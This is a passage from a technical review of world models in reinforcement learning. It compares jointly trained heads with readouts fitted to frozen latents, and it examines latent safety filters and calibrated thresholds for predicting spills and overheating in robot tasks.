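The decoder was a joint head. Guei and colleagues added its loss to MuZero's and minimised the sum, and they describe no stop-gradient. They also present reconstruction as a way to improve the dynamics network, which a detached decoder could not do.

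| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board (Elo rating) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4529 | 3733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

For the two board games, Guei and colleagues fixed the plain model's rating at 1000 and had the two models play each other 200 times. A lead of 89 points means winning about five games in eight. They also trained Go models with other decoder weights. The ratings were 1131 at λ = 0.1, 919 at 0.5, 1089 at 1 and 947 at 2. This irregular variation probably reflects differences between training runs, which are larger than the gain in the table. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect overall play.

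The weight did affect how readable the latents were. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. But large weights sometimes caused spikes in the decoder loss that damaged both the images and the agent's play, so Guei and colleagues capped the decoder's gradients.

Even at a weight of 25, the decoded images of Breakout lacked the ball. The agent averaged 359 points, which would be very unlikely without information about the ball, so the latent probably encodes the ball and the decoder fails to reproduce it. The decoder's loss sums errors over all pixels, and the ball covers very few of them. A joint head can therefore still miss a consequence that contributes little to its loss.

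The decoder also performed worse than the value head on some of the latents that the planner uses. In Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of the game into positions that can't occur. The decoded boards became blurred there, but the value head still predicted the correct winner for about ten more steps, so a blurred board didn't mean that the latents had lost information about the outcome.

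Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five other environments: two maze and puzzle games and three simulated bodies. They describe final performance as "relatively unchanged", but early learning was faster in every environment except the simulated humanoid. This speedup shows that the decoder's gradient reached the model, since a detached decoder could not have affected how fast the agent learned.

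The clearest benefit came in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a double pendulum and rarely receives a reward. Hamrick and colleagues tested a variant that used search to compute training targets but not to choose actions, and it earned reward only with the reconstruction loss. An extra head seems to help most when the main loss gives the model little to learn from, which also fits the contrast between the ball task and Push-T.

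### Which gradients Dreamer relies on

Dreamer trains its latent on both reconstruction and rewards, so researchers can block either signal to test how much it contributes. Hafner and colleagues did this for DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one version they stopped the gradients of the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent, and in the other they stopped the gradients of image reconstruction. DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

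This experiment suggests that, on average, the gradient from DreamerV3's joint reward head contributes much less to a useful latent than reconstruction does. The fact that a head was trained jointly therefore does not show how much it changed the model.

One reason may be that the losses differ in size. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, gives the reconstruction, reward and continuation terms the same weight. But an image loss adds up errors over thousands of pixels, while a reward loss covers a single number.

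*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this imbalance in DreamerV2, the previous version. The reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, agents needed considerably less experience to learn with a reward weight of 10 or 100 than with the default of 1. Removing the image loss gave worse and more variable results.

These findings are compatible with the DreamerV3 experiment. Blocking a gradient that is already small changes little, but that result doesn't show what a stronger gradient would do.

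One of these tasks shows how a head can change the consequences a model predicts. Ma and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recordings in which a robot arm tries to lift a lever. With the default reward weight, the world model learned a false connection between the movements of the arm and the lever. In the example they show, the arm fails to lift the lever, and the model incorrectly predicts both the lever's movement and the reward. With a weight of 100, the model predicts both correctly. On average, the true state of the scene was also easier to recover from latents trained with a higher reward weight.

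Raising the reward weight produced a better world model, but examining the corrected model can't show that the default model wrongly predicts the lever will rise.

### Choosing the head weight

Ma and colleagues propose adjusting the weights automatically. Each loss L enters the total as

L/σ + log(1 + σ)

where σ is a positive number that the training procedure learns along with the network. The effective weight is 1/σ. If the second term were simply log σ, the best σ would equal L, so every loss would contribute the same amount and a loss of 0.01 would get a weight of 100. Ma and colleagues found that such extreme weights could make training unstable. Adding the 1 reduces the weight in this example to about 9.5.

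The reported absolute gains from balancing the losses range from 10% to 69% on visual robot tasks. On one assembly task, the agent trained with balanced losses succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the standard agent failed to learn anything useful. Gains are expected to be marginal where the images are clean and the important objects are large, because the image loss dominates less there. Balancing should matter for small details, such as a grain of rice on a plate.

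However, two losses of the same size can influence the encoder unequally, because gradients determine how its weights change and the two losses can have very different gradients. Ma and colleagues list better measures of each task's contribution as future work.

The same problem makes head weights hard to compare between studies. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1, Guei and colleagues 25 for the Atari games, and Zahorodnii 64, but these weights multiply losses on different scales. Advice to "keep the head weight small" therefore means little by itself. It would be more informative to compare the size of the head's weighted gradient with that of the world model's gradient during training. If the weight is too small, the head may affect the latent so little that it can't learn to report the consequence accurately.

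### Removing the head's influence later in training

Zahorodnii suggests, but did not test, annealing: using the head loss early in training and gradually reducing its weight to zero. In his experiments, the loss curves with and without the head ran roughly parallel after an early stage, so most of the benefit seemed to arise near the start. Annealing would also remove the need for labels later in training.

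Annealing λ to zero might keep training from ending at a compromise between the two losses, because only the world-model loss updates the model after that point. The model could still reach a different solution from an otherwise identical model trained without the head, because the head has changed the weights from which this last stage starts.

The information may not stay in the latent after the head stops influencing it, but it should if it helps prediction or if nothing else in training displaces it. Zhu and colleagues report that their head reduced latent-prediction error, which gives some reason to think the red ball's position would stay. Otherwise, the encoder could go back to leaving it out. The readout would also have to keep training behind a stop-gradient, because the latent would keep changing. This would still require some labels, which reduces one of annealing's advantages.

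### Which results get published

The published comparisons probably overstate how often joint heads help. Zahorodnii, Zhu and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues each proposed a technique, and a head that makes no difference is harder to publish. Zhu and colleagues do report failures, but they put the pairing results in an appendix and give their observation about deeper heads in a single remark without numbers.

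The two MuZero studies mainly examined how planning works, so the researchers had less reason to want the decoder to improve play. Both found little change in final performance. This is consistent with selective publication but isn't strong evidence for it, because a decoder for whole observations differs from a head for a few chosen quantities. Published work also includes harmful heads, such as An and colleagues' contact head, which lowered a robot's success rate when the head's gradient reached the main network.

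None of these world-model experiments used a head for a rare event. Ball positions and pixels provide a varied target at every step, whereas nearly every image in a spill dataset may have the label "no spill". A head can get a low average loss on such data by always predicting a low probability of a spill, and its gradient on most images will then be close to zero. So the large gains in the ball task may not carry over to a spill head unless its training data contain enough spills.

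## How readouts are fitted to frozen latents

A readout fitted to frozen latents cannot change what a world model predicts or which plan its planner selects. But it can still misrepresent the model's predictions, depending on how engineers fit and test it.

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) train a stack of up to four world models together. The lowest is LeWorldModel, and each higher model compresses the latents of the one below and covers twice as much time with each prediction. No loss term specifies which facts a level should keep, so they fit readouts to find out which ones it does keep.

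### The procedure

Readouts are fitted after the world models are trained and all their weights are fixed. The encoders run on every frame of a held-out set of recordings, and one latent per frame is stored for each level. Fitting a readout is then ordinary supervised learning, with latents as inputs and known facts about the scene as labels.

The labels come from the simulator. In one environment, a four-legged robot called an ant walks through a maze, and the targets are its position (two numbers) and its posture and movement (27 numbers). In another, an agent steers a dot through four rooms while a distractor dot wanders on its own and occasionally teleports. The targets are the positions of both dots.

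For each target and level, Zhang and colleagues train a separate network with one hidden layer of 512 units to minimise squared error. In the maze, they fit it on 500,000 recorded steps and score it on another 50,000. The score takes the target's variance into account:

normalised error = average, over the target's numbers, of (mean squared error ÷ variance)

A normalised error of 0 means perfect recovery, and 1 is the error of a readout that ignores the latent and always outputs the average. This scale is useful for rare consequences, where a readout can be highly accurate without using the latent. If 1% of frames show a spill, a readout that always outputs a probability of 0.01 classifies 99% of frames correctly, but its normalised error is 1. Because the error is averaged over coordinates, an error of 0.5 for a position may mean that both coordinates are half recoverable or that one is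 recovered perfectly and the other not at all.

The readouts recovered the agent's position accurately at all four levels in both environments, but they recovered the ant's body state and the distractor's position less accurately at higher levels. The readouts have the same design at every level, so the difference most likely comes from the latents. The ant's world model receives the 27 numbers that describe its body state as an input alongside the image, so recovering them at the lowest level shows that the encoder passed them on, but not whether it could have inferred them from the image.

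### Unseen episodes and untrained networks

Neighbouring frames of a recording look almost the same. If engineers split frames randomly between the fitting and test sets, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the fitting set, so a readout can score well by memorising. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) avoids this by splitting its 20,000 observations by trajectory, which keeps all frames of an episode in the same set.

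The number of episodes also limits how precise the test is. Zhang and colleagues score their readouts for Push-T, a block-pushing task, on 2,500 steps, about as many as in 20 average episodes. That is enough for the block's position, which varies throughout an episode, but a spill that happens at most once per episode would give no more than about 20 positive cases.

A readout can score well on unseen episodes even if training didn't put the information into the latent. An encoder with random weights usually gives different latents to different images, so a sufficiently powerful readout can learn to recognise objects from them. To isolate the effect of training, researchers can fit the same readout to an untrained encoder with the same architecture and count only the improvement over that baseline. Zahorodnii made this comparison for Flappy Bird. Zhang and colleagues instead compare levels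 with one another, which suits their question about what higher levels discard but doesn't show how much an untrained encoder would have kept.

As another control, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a readout on the true state of the environment with shuffled labels, so that there is nothing to learn. The resulting error shows how a useless readout scores, much like the 1 on Zhang and colleagues' scale. This control can't replace the untrained encoder, because it doesn't involve an encoder.

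### Fitting a readout while the latent moves

A detached readout also doesn't affect the world model, but it has to learn from latents whose meaning changes during training. Suppose each training step of the world model shifts the ideal readout weight by δ in the same direction, and each training step of the readout closes a fraction k of the gap between its weight and the ideal one. The gap stops growing when k × gap = δ, so it settles at δ/k. With k = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the readout's weight stays 0.1 away from the ideal for as long as the ideal keeps shifting at that rate.

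A poor score in the middle of training may therefore mean only that the readout is lagging. If the world model's learning rate falls to zero by the end of training, δ falls with it and the readout catches up. Otherwise, engineers can freeze the world model's weights and keep fitting the readout for a while, which turns the detached readout into a probe on frozen latents.

A detached readout is useful because it gives a running record of when a fact becomes readable. Frozen readouts on saved copies of the model give the same record without the lag, but engineers have to fit a separate readout for each copy.

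*Dreamer-CDP* shows why someone would choose a detached image decoder. The paper removes Dreamer's image reconstruction loss and trains the model to predict an internal vector instead. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, its agent scores 16.2%, compared with 14.5% for the standard DreamerV3. Without the reconstruction loss, nothing trains a decoder, so the researchers add one behind a stop-gradient to produce pictures.

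These pictures appear beside those of ordinary Dreamer, whose decoder is a joint head. If the two sets differ in quality, one latent may contain less information, or it may contain as much but be harder to decode because no decoder's gradient shaped it. Fitting a new decoder to each model's frozen latents would make both decoders probes, although the reconstruction loss would still have shaped Dreamer's latents.

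A stop-gradient on one readout doesn't prevent other readouts from shaping the latent. In *Dreamer-CDP*, the reward head is trained jointly with the model, and the agent's score drops to 12.7% when that head's gradient no longer reaches the model. The decoder therefore produces its images from a latent partly shaped by rewards.

### A decoder that answers questions

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of a detached readout. Its agents explore a simulated L-shaped room containing objects drawn at random from 50 shapes and 10 colours. Each agent has a first-person view of the room and earns a point for each object it visits. A recurrent network carries the agent's memory from step to step.

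Das and colleagues' readout is a second recurrent network that starts from the agent's memory vector, receives a question such as "What shape is the green object?", and outputs one word. It trains alongside the agent, with a stop-gradient that keeps its loss from changing the agent. They score its answers at the end of each 30-second episode, when the object may be out of sight, so the answer has to come from memory.

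Das and colleagues compare three agents. One learns only from the exploration reward. The other two also learn to predict future observations. The contrastive agent learns to tell the true future observation apart from observations in other episodes, and the image-predicting agent generates the future image pixel by pixel. For comparison, a question-only agent receives blank images, which shows how often the readout can guess the answer from the question alone. Das and colleagues also test a version without the stop-gradient, which makes the readout a joint head.

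| Accuracy | All questions | Shape | Colour | Is there a …? | Colour of an object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29% | 4% | 10% | 63% | 9% |
| Reward only | 31% | 4% | 10% | 54% | 9% |
| Contrastive prediction | 32% | 6% | 8% | 64% | 10% |
| Image prediction | 60% | 72% | 81% | 72% | 59% |
| No stop-gradient | 63% | 96% | 81% | 60% | 72% |

The other rows have to be compared with the question-only row, in which the readout receives no information about the room. That readout is already 63% accurate on whether an object is present, so an accuracy of 64% is barely an improvement. On one type of question about equal numbers of objects, guessing is 70% accurate and the image-predicting agent only 73%.

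Both predictive agents collected more reward than the agent without a prediction loss, but for most types of question the readout worked only on the agent that generated images. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that a fact can be read from its memory.

Removing the stop-gradient raised accuracy on shapes from 72% to 96%, so some of this agent's knowledge of shapes came from the questions rather than from exploring and predicting. Accuracy on colours did not change, and accuracy on whether an object is present fell by 12 points. Das and colleagues suggest that the different questions and the exploration task may compete with one another.

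They also checked whether the readout was too weak for the other agents. Deeper readouts, up to 12 layers, answered more questions from the image-predicting agent's memory, but no depth helped with the agent that learned only from reward. This is much more convincing evidence of a difference between the agents than a single accuracy figure would be. The readout also did better than chance on combinations of colour and shape missing from its training questions, so it hadn't merely memorised pairs.

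All of these questions are about the room's current state. The image-predicting agent has a network that simulates future states, but Das and colleagues' readout starts from the current memory. The readout could learn to answer whether there is a chair, but its results don't show whether the simulated future contains a chair that has fallen over.

### The shift from encoded to predicted latents

Engineers fit most of the readouts above on encoded latents, because each recorded image comes with a latent and a label. But a readout that checks plans has to work on predicted latents.

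A predicted latent may not resemble any encoded latent, because errors accumulate and the model averages over possible futures. The readout was not trained on such vectors, but it will still output a probability for them.

Engineers can instead fit the readout on predicted latents. They take a recorded episode, compute a rollout from an early frame using the actions the robot took, and label each predicted latent with what happened at that moment. This usually makes a better alarm, but it also lets the readout compensate for the dynamics model's errors. Suppose the model always predicts that a tilted bottle will empty one step later than it does. A readout fitted on predicted latents can learn to report the spill one step before the model predicts it, so its forecasts will be right but won't reveal the model's error.

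A readout fitted only on encoded latents cannot learn this correction, so it is a stricter test of what the model predicts. But if it fails, the prediction may be wrong, or it may be right but in a form the readout was not fitted on. Fitting both readouts and testing each on encoded and predicted latents helps to separate these cases.

### Paired probes for true and predicted transitions

*ATM* makes this comparison for actions. One probe estimates the robot's action from the encoded latents before and after a step. The other does the same, but with a predicted latent for the state after the step. Both probes are small two-layer networks, and the world model stays frozen. Testing each probe on both kinds of transition gives four errors.

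Because the dynamics model takes the action as input, the predicted latent can contain a trace of the action even if the action has no such effect in the real world. A probe fitted on predicted transitions can use this trace to recover the action accurately, yet fail on true transitions. *ATM* found this pattern in several models.

To produce it deliberately, the researchers trained versions of LeWorldModel with an extra, jointly trained head that recovers the action from true transitions, predicted transitions or both. They then discarded these heads and fitted new probes to the frozen models. The table gives the results for a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, with each probe tested on the kind of transition it was fitted on.

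| Joint head during training | Probe error, true transitions | Probe error, predicted transitions | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 37 | 74% |
| On true transitions | 15.9 | 15 | 84% |
| On predicted transitions | 33.8 | 11 | 78% |
| On both | 15.4 | 9 | 84% |

Of the two single-head versions, the one with the head on predicted transitions made actions easier to recover from predictions but improved planning less. On two simpler tasks, however, it did at least as well as the version with the head on true transitions. In two-room navigation, it raised success from 87% to 94%, compared with 92% for the head on true transitions. A mismatch between predicted and true transitions therefore doesn't always harm planning.

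Across a larger pool of models for the cube task, ranking models by the true-transition probe's error matched their order of planning success much better than ranking them by the usual prediction loss (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.50). The gap between that probe's errors on true and predicted transitions is a useful warning about the probe, but adding a penalty for it raised the correlation only to 0.82, even though the researchers had tuned the penalty's weight on the same models.

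These probes recover an action, which is a cause, whereas a spill is an effect. The same design carries over to a spill readout, where a low error in each of the four tests would mean something different:

| | Tested on encoded latents | Tested on predicted latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on encoded latents | A spill is readable once it has happened | A predicted spill looks like a real one |
| Fitted on predicted latents | Signs of a spill in predictions also apply to real spills | The prediction contains enough to work out a spill |

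If a readout fitted on predicted latents works on them, but one fitted on encoded latents fails on them, the predicted latents contain enough information to work out the spill, but in a different form from encoded latents. A planner that compares predicted latents with an encoded goal might then miss the spill, although only an intervention on the latent could confirm that.

### Readouts that are too strong or too weak

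A small example can illustrate a general problem with readouts that arises when a latent holds "enough to work out a spill". A jug has its spout on the left or the right, and a robot tilts it to the left or the right. The jug pours if it is tilted toward its spout. Suppose the latent stores the side of the spout as one number, +1 or −1, and the direction of the tilt as another, and all four combinations are equally common.

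The latent stores only two numbers, the spout and the tilt. Neither number by itself is related to the answer for "pours", so the best linear readout always outputs 0.5 and has a normalised error of 1. A readout with a small hidden layer can multiply the two numbers and reach an error of zero. These errors suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model represents pouring, even though the latent is the same. They differ because the nonlinear readout itself computes the consequence from the spout and the tilt.

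Unlike a powerful jointly trained head, a powerful readout fitted to frozen latents leaves them unchanged, but it makes the world model appear to have computed more of the prediction than it did.

Reporting both linear and nonlinear results, as *Delta-JEPA* does, shows how much a linear readout misses. In Zhu and colleagues' plain Push-T model, the nonlinear readout's error was about a tenth of the linear one's, so anyone who fitted only the linear readout would have badly underestimated how much information the latent contained.

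Giving the readout several latents at once has a similar effect to making it more powerful. For LeWorldModel, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* also fits a nonlinear probe on three consecutive latents, because the model works with a short window of images. This probe can compute an object's speed by subtracting one position from the next, even if no single latent contains the speed. Using three latents is fair if the model's predictions also depend on all three, but recovering the speed this way doesn't show that the model has computed it.

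For forecasts, engineers can also, with little extra work, fit the same readout on the current encoded latent and the planned actions, without a rollout. If this readout predicts spills as well as one fitted on the predicted latents, the second readout's accuracy is no evidence that the dynamics model contributed anything. A comparison with an untrained encoder can't replace this check, because training may have made a bottle's tilt and fill level easier to read without the dynamics model learning to predict their consequences.

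### Pictures of predicted futures

An image decoder seems to remove the need to choose targets, since a person can look at the picture and judge. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) used one in *Mind the Gap* to investigate a planner that failed. They froze LeWorldModel and added a second dynamics model that predicts further ahead and proposes intermediate goals. Adding this model reduced success in Push-T from 52.7% to 38.7% when the goal was 50 steps away.

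Caselli and colleagues fitted the decoder on encoded latents first and then on predicted latents as well, always with the real future image as the target. The decoded predictions were recognisable and only moderately worse than the decoded real observations, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 33.1 decibels against 36.9. They infer from this that a complete loss of visual information is unlikely to explain the failures.

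These pictures, however, came from predictions under recorded actions. When the planner chose the actions, its intermediate goals decoded into diffuse images with poorly placed objects. The first intermediate latent had a squared error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 under recorded actions, although the planner's last latent had an error of only 0.011. The planner had found actions that seemed to reach the right end point through a poor intermediate goal. A readout that passes its test on recorded actions may therefore be unreliable on the plans it is supposed to check. Testing it on those plans requires executing some of them, preferably in a simulator, to get labels.

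A diffuse image is also ambiguous, because the latent may match no scene the robot could reach or may be unlike those the decoder was trained on. Caselli and colleagues have other evidence for the first explanation. When they replaced the planner's intermediate goals with latents of real future observations, success rose to 73.3%. Keeping the search close to action sequences from the training data made the images sharper and raised success from 38.7% to 48.7%. But it also brought the latents closer to the decoder's training data, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations.

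Zhang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar symptom. When they decode plans for a real robot arm, the images become blurrier along the rollout. They attribute this to the decoder's limits, not to a failure of planning. But the decoder is the same at every step, so its capacity alone can't explain why the blur increases. The later latents must differ from the earlier ones, because they have drifted from the encoded latents used to fit the decoder, or because they average over several futures, or both.

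One of these plans was no closer to a human expert's path than keeping the arm still would have been, yet its decoded images clearly show the gripper descending towards the object. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the plan reflected the object's location. That may be right, but a decoder fitted on videos of robots picking things up could also tend to draw grippers near objects when the latent is unclear.

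A decoder can store anything that stays the same across its training images in its own weights and draw it without information from the latent. In a maze with a fixed layout, it needs only the ant's position to draw the surrounding walls, so a correctly drawn wall doesn't show that the latent contains the wall. Likewise, a neatly drawn clean plate in the rice task could be what the decoder draws by default.

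A high image score does little to rule this out. A peak signal-to-noise ratio of 33.1 decibels means that the mean squared error is about 1/2,000 of the squared brightness range. Caselli and colleagues' images have 50,176 pixels, so about 25 completely wrong pixels would account for the whole error. A picture with that score could be missing a few spilled grains.

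## Consequences that the latent does not contain

If the encoder gives two scenes the same latent, any readout fitted to that latent gives both scenes the same answer, no matter how powerful it is or how many labels it learns from. This limit is the strongest argument for letting a head's gradient update the world model. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove the limit in one line in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* and distinguish two causes. The two scenes may produce identical observations, or the observations may differ and the encoder may discard the difference. Training the encoder differently can help only in the second case, because in the first it receives the same input for both scenes.

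### A block that the encoder dropped

Mootz and colleagues tested the second case with a ball that a planner steers through a maze. A block sits at a random place in the maze, visible in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action leads to a collision in one scene but not in the other.

A classifier on the frozen latent separated none of the pairs. The distance between the two latents in a pair was about 1/80,000 of the typical distance between latents from different pairs. When the researchers trained the same world model with a joint head for the collision label, that fraction rose to about 1/90, and the classifier separated 10% of the pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, the classifier separated 86%.

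So the images and labels were good enough to learn about the block, but training with the joint head put little information about it into the latent. Mootz and colleagues don't establish why. The head's gradient may have been too weak relative to that of the prediction loss, and the separate encoder's different architecture may also have contributed to the gap. The result comes from one environment and one training run of each world model, but it shows that a joint head doesn't guarantee that the missing fact enters the latent.

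The separate encoder also gave the best alarm. With it, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as with no alarm, compared with 39% for the frozen latent and 32% for the jointly trained latent. But this alarm uses the current observation and the proposed action, not a predicted latent. It can warn of a collision that the world model doesn't predict, so its warnings aren't evidence of what the world model predicts.

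Engineers can also fine-tune the encoder with a safety loss after the world model is trained. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot and two simulated vehicles. Fine-tuned encoders led to fewer safety violations than frozen ones in 16 of 18 cases, but some filters became too cautious. In one driving task, fine-tuning the R3M encoder reduced violations from 73 to 49 per episode, but the car reached its goal in 32% of episodes instead of 86%.

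Fine-tuning also made the dynamics model unusable, because it had learned to predict the old latents. Tabbara and colleagues could still judge actions with a value network, but they would have had to retrain the dynamics model to compute rollouts. Anyone reading the original model's predictions would need the old encoder.

### Wax that overheats out of sight

Kim and colleagues study the harder case, in which the observation itself lacks the needed information. Besides the rice task, they had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hot plate. The arm must lift the pan before the wax overheats. A colour camera shows some of the melting, and an infrared camera measures the heat. The wax is labelled as overheated, and the task as failed, when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeds 0.75.

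They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images together. To measure how much each kind of observation reveals about safety, they used mutual information. Let Y be the safety label and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the observation, and H(Y | X) the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Then

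normalised information = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

A value of 0 means that the observation reveals nothing about the label, and 1 means that it settles the matter.

Nobody knows H(Y | X) exactly, so Kim and colleagues estimate it by fitting a linear probe to the frozen image encoder's output, correcting the probe's probabilities on separate recordings, and measuring its cross-entropy on further ones. On average, no probe can have a cross-entropy below H(Y | X), so this method gives a lower bound on the information. For example, if a quarter of all frames are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.81 bits, and a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.63 bits gives a bound of (0.81 − 0.63) / 0.81, or about 0.22 of H(Y).

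For the wax, the score was 0.221 with colour images alone and 0.853 with both kinds. Accuracy would have made the colour images look much better. In a simulated version of the task, a probe on colour images classified 86% of frames correctly, but its normalised information was only 0.18.

A low value may mean only that the linear probe is too simple, and the hardware estimates rest on four test recordings. But the large difference between 0.22 and 0.85 is consistent with what one would expect from the sensors. The latent doesn't determine whether the current state is safe, which Kim and colleagues call an *estimation gap*.

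The gap affected the backup plan as well as the alarm. In the wax task, reinforcement learning finds the backup plan inside the world model's rollouts by searching for actions that keep the lowest predicted safety score as high as possible. When the colour-only controller intervened, its backup plan left the pan on the hot plate in 17 of 20 trials.

In the simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but the colour image shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. In a world model trained on such images, the classifier labels the latents that follow from driving out as failures, but not those that follow from staying. The backup policy therefore stops the vehicle in the hot region, where it overheats without any visible sign. With infrared images in the training data and as input, the policy learned to drive out.

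According to the appendix, Kim and colleagues passed the failure classifier's loss back through the entire world model in the wax task. The colour-only model therefore had a jointly trained head for the consequence that mattered, rather than a frozen readout, but the gap remained.

### Infrared images as a training target

Their remedy was a third world model that receives only colour images, so the robot needs no infrared camera at run time. During training, a decoder must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from the model's latents, which makes the infrared decoder another joint head.

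Both heads learn from the same sensor, because the failure labels come from the infrared images. But each infrared image provides more information for training than its label does, because the label changes only when the wax crosses the limit, while the images show the wax warming and cooling throughout.

The table compares the three models. The F1 score measures how well 16-step rollouts forecast safe and unsafe outcomes. A perfect forecast scores 1. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the wax's brightness when the controller intervened.

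| World model | Information about current safety | F1 of forecasts | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.22 | 0.899 | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour input, infrared as extra target | 0.15 | 0.943 | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Colour and infrared input | 0.85 | 0.986 | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The extra target changed the robot's behaviour completely, but the encoder's output still revealed little about whether the wax was too hot. The drop from 0.22 to 0.15 probably means nothing with so few test recordings, but it matters that the value didn't rise towards 0.85.

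These results make sense if the added training taught the model how actions change the risk but not how hot the pan is. Lifting the pan cools the wax at any temperature, so a model can learn this effect without information about the current temperature. The effect is enough to find the right backup plan, but not to decide when to start it. The third controller intervened at widely varying temperatures, when the wax was still well below the limit of 0.75, while the controller with infrared input waited until just before the limit.

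Kim and colleagues caution that their experiments can't separate the effect of better latents from that of better dynamics. The information measure can't separate them either, because it covers only the image encoder's output. The world model also has a recurrent memory, which could contain a rough temperature estimate based on how long the pan has been on the plate. Fitting a temperature readout to the full latent would test for such an estimate.

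### Rice that has not come out yet

In the rice task, the colour-only model detects a visible spill but can't reliably predict one from images of the opaque bottle. Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap*. They compared this model with one that also receives data from a touch sensor, which can help tell a full bottle from an empty one.

The forecasts' overall F1 scores were close, at 0.988 for the colour-only model and 0.991 for the model with touch, presumably because most rollouts are easy to judge from the image. But on the rollouts where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times in four.

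Here the remedy left the latent alone and changed only the threshold at which the robot refuses a plan. The procedure, called conformal calibration, works as follows:

1. The robot tilts a full bottle 50 times, and each time the rice spills.
2. For each of these spills, the researchers record the highest failure probability that the readout gave along the rollout.
3. They sort the 50 values and use the sixth-lowest as the threshold.

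If the next spill comes from the same conditions as these 50, its value is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the order. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the first six, which has a probability of 6/51, just under the 12% target. This holds however poor the model's forecasts are.

A model that predicts failure poorly needs a low threshold. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch, but 0.02 for the colour-only model because that model had given several real spills a failure probability of 2% or less.

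Kim and colleagues then ran each controller 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. With a full bottle, both controllers let the robot pour in 14% of trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the controller with touch let it pour in 60% of trials and the colour-only controller in 18%.

The colour-only controller treated full and empty bottles almost alike. If half of all bottles are full and the image contains no clue, the best possible forecast for a tilt is 50% whether the bottle is full or empty, so the controller will accept both plans or refuse both, whatever its threshold. A joint head trained on the same images couldn't do better unless it found some incidental clue. Only another sensor, or an action that tests the bottle's weight, could show whether the bottle is full.

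Calibration also leaves the readout's numbers unchanged, even though it makes the decision safer. A predicted spill probability of 3% now stops the robot, but it still gives a person almost no information about how likely a spill is.

Kim and colleagues trained the rice classifier on 16-step rollouts but don't specify whether its gradient reached the world model, so it is less clear than in the wax task whether the classifier was a joint head. They list 20,000 training steps for the world model and 1,000 for the classifier, which suggests they fitted the classifier afterwards. If so, the rice experiment shows what a frozen readout can achieve with a calibrated threshold. The wax experiment compares different joint heads. Neither experiment compares a joint head with a frozen readout on otherwise identical models.

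### Can anyone recover an agent's expectations after training?

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) makes a more general argument against explaining agents after the fact. It examines agents that have no world model. For each situation and action, such an agent learns a single number, the Q-value, which estimates total future reward.

In one example, an agent chooses between two routes, and each leads to a reward of 2 if the second move is right. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the value alone does not identify the route. The same problem would arise with spills. A value of −5 could mean a certain loss of 5 or an even chance of losing 10.

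Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can recover an agent's intended outcomes in general. Their example supports a narrower claim, that the value alone doesn't reveal those outcomes. Someone who also knew the environment could follow both routes and see where they end. But this would show what really happens, which may differ from the outcomes the agent's values are based on. One of their agents learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. It stopped drawing cards too early because its values overstated the chance of going over 21, an error that simulating the real game wouldn't reveal.

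The solution is to keep a second table during training, the *belief map*, which stores how often the agent is expected to visit each future state. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it updates the map by the same rule. If both tables start at zero, the Q-value exactly equals the sum of each state's expected visits times its reward.

The map has to be trained alongside the agent, but like a detached readout, it never alters what the agent learns. The paper therefore supports recording expectations during training, but does not support letting errors in that record change the agent. The exact match between map and values holds only for tables. Yau and colleagues also trained neural networks to approximate the map, without that guarantee.

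A world model avoids much of the problem because it computes a predicted latent for each proposed action, in addition to any total. In the example with two routes, an engineer could enter each first move and compare the two predicted futures. The argument still applies to Dreamer's critic and MuZero's value head, whose outputs summarise many possible futures in one number. It may also apply to MuZero's latents, because MuZero's training does not require different latents for outcomes that never differ in reward, value or best move.

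Even without a world model, an agent's behaviour can reveal a good deal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of an agent that can achieve many multi-step goals determine how its environment responds to actions. They offer the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together. Its choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed, and many such choices narrow down the probability P that an action leads to a given state. The error of the estimate is at most

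√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

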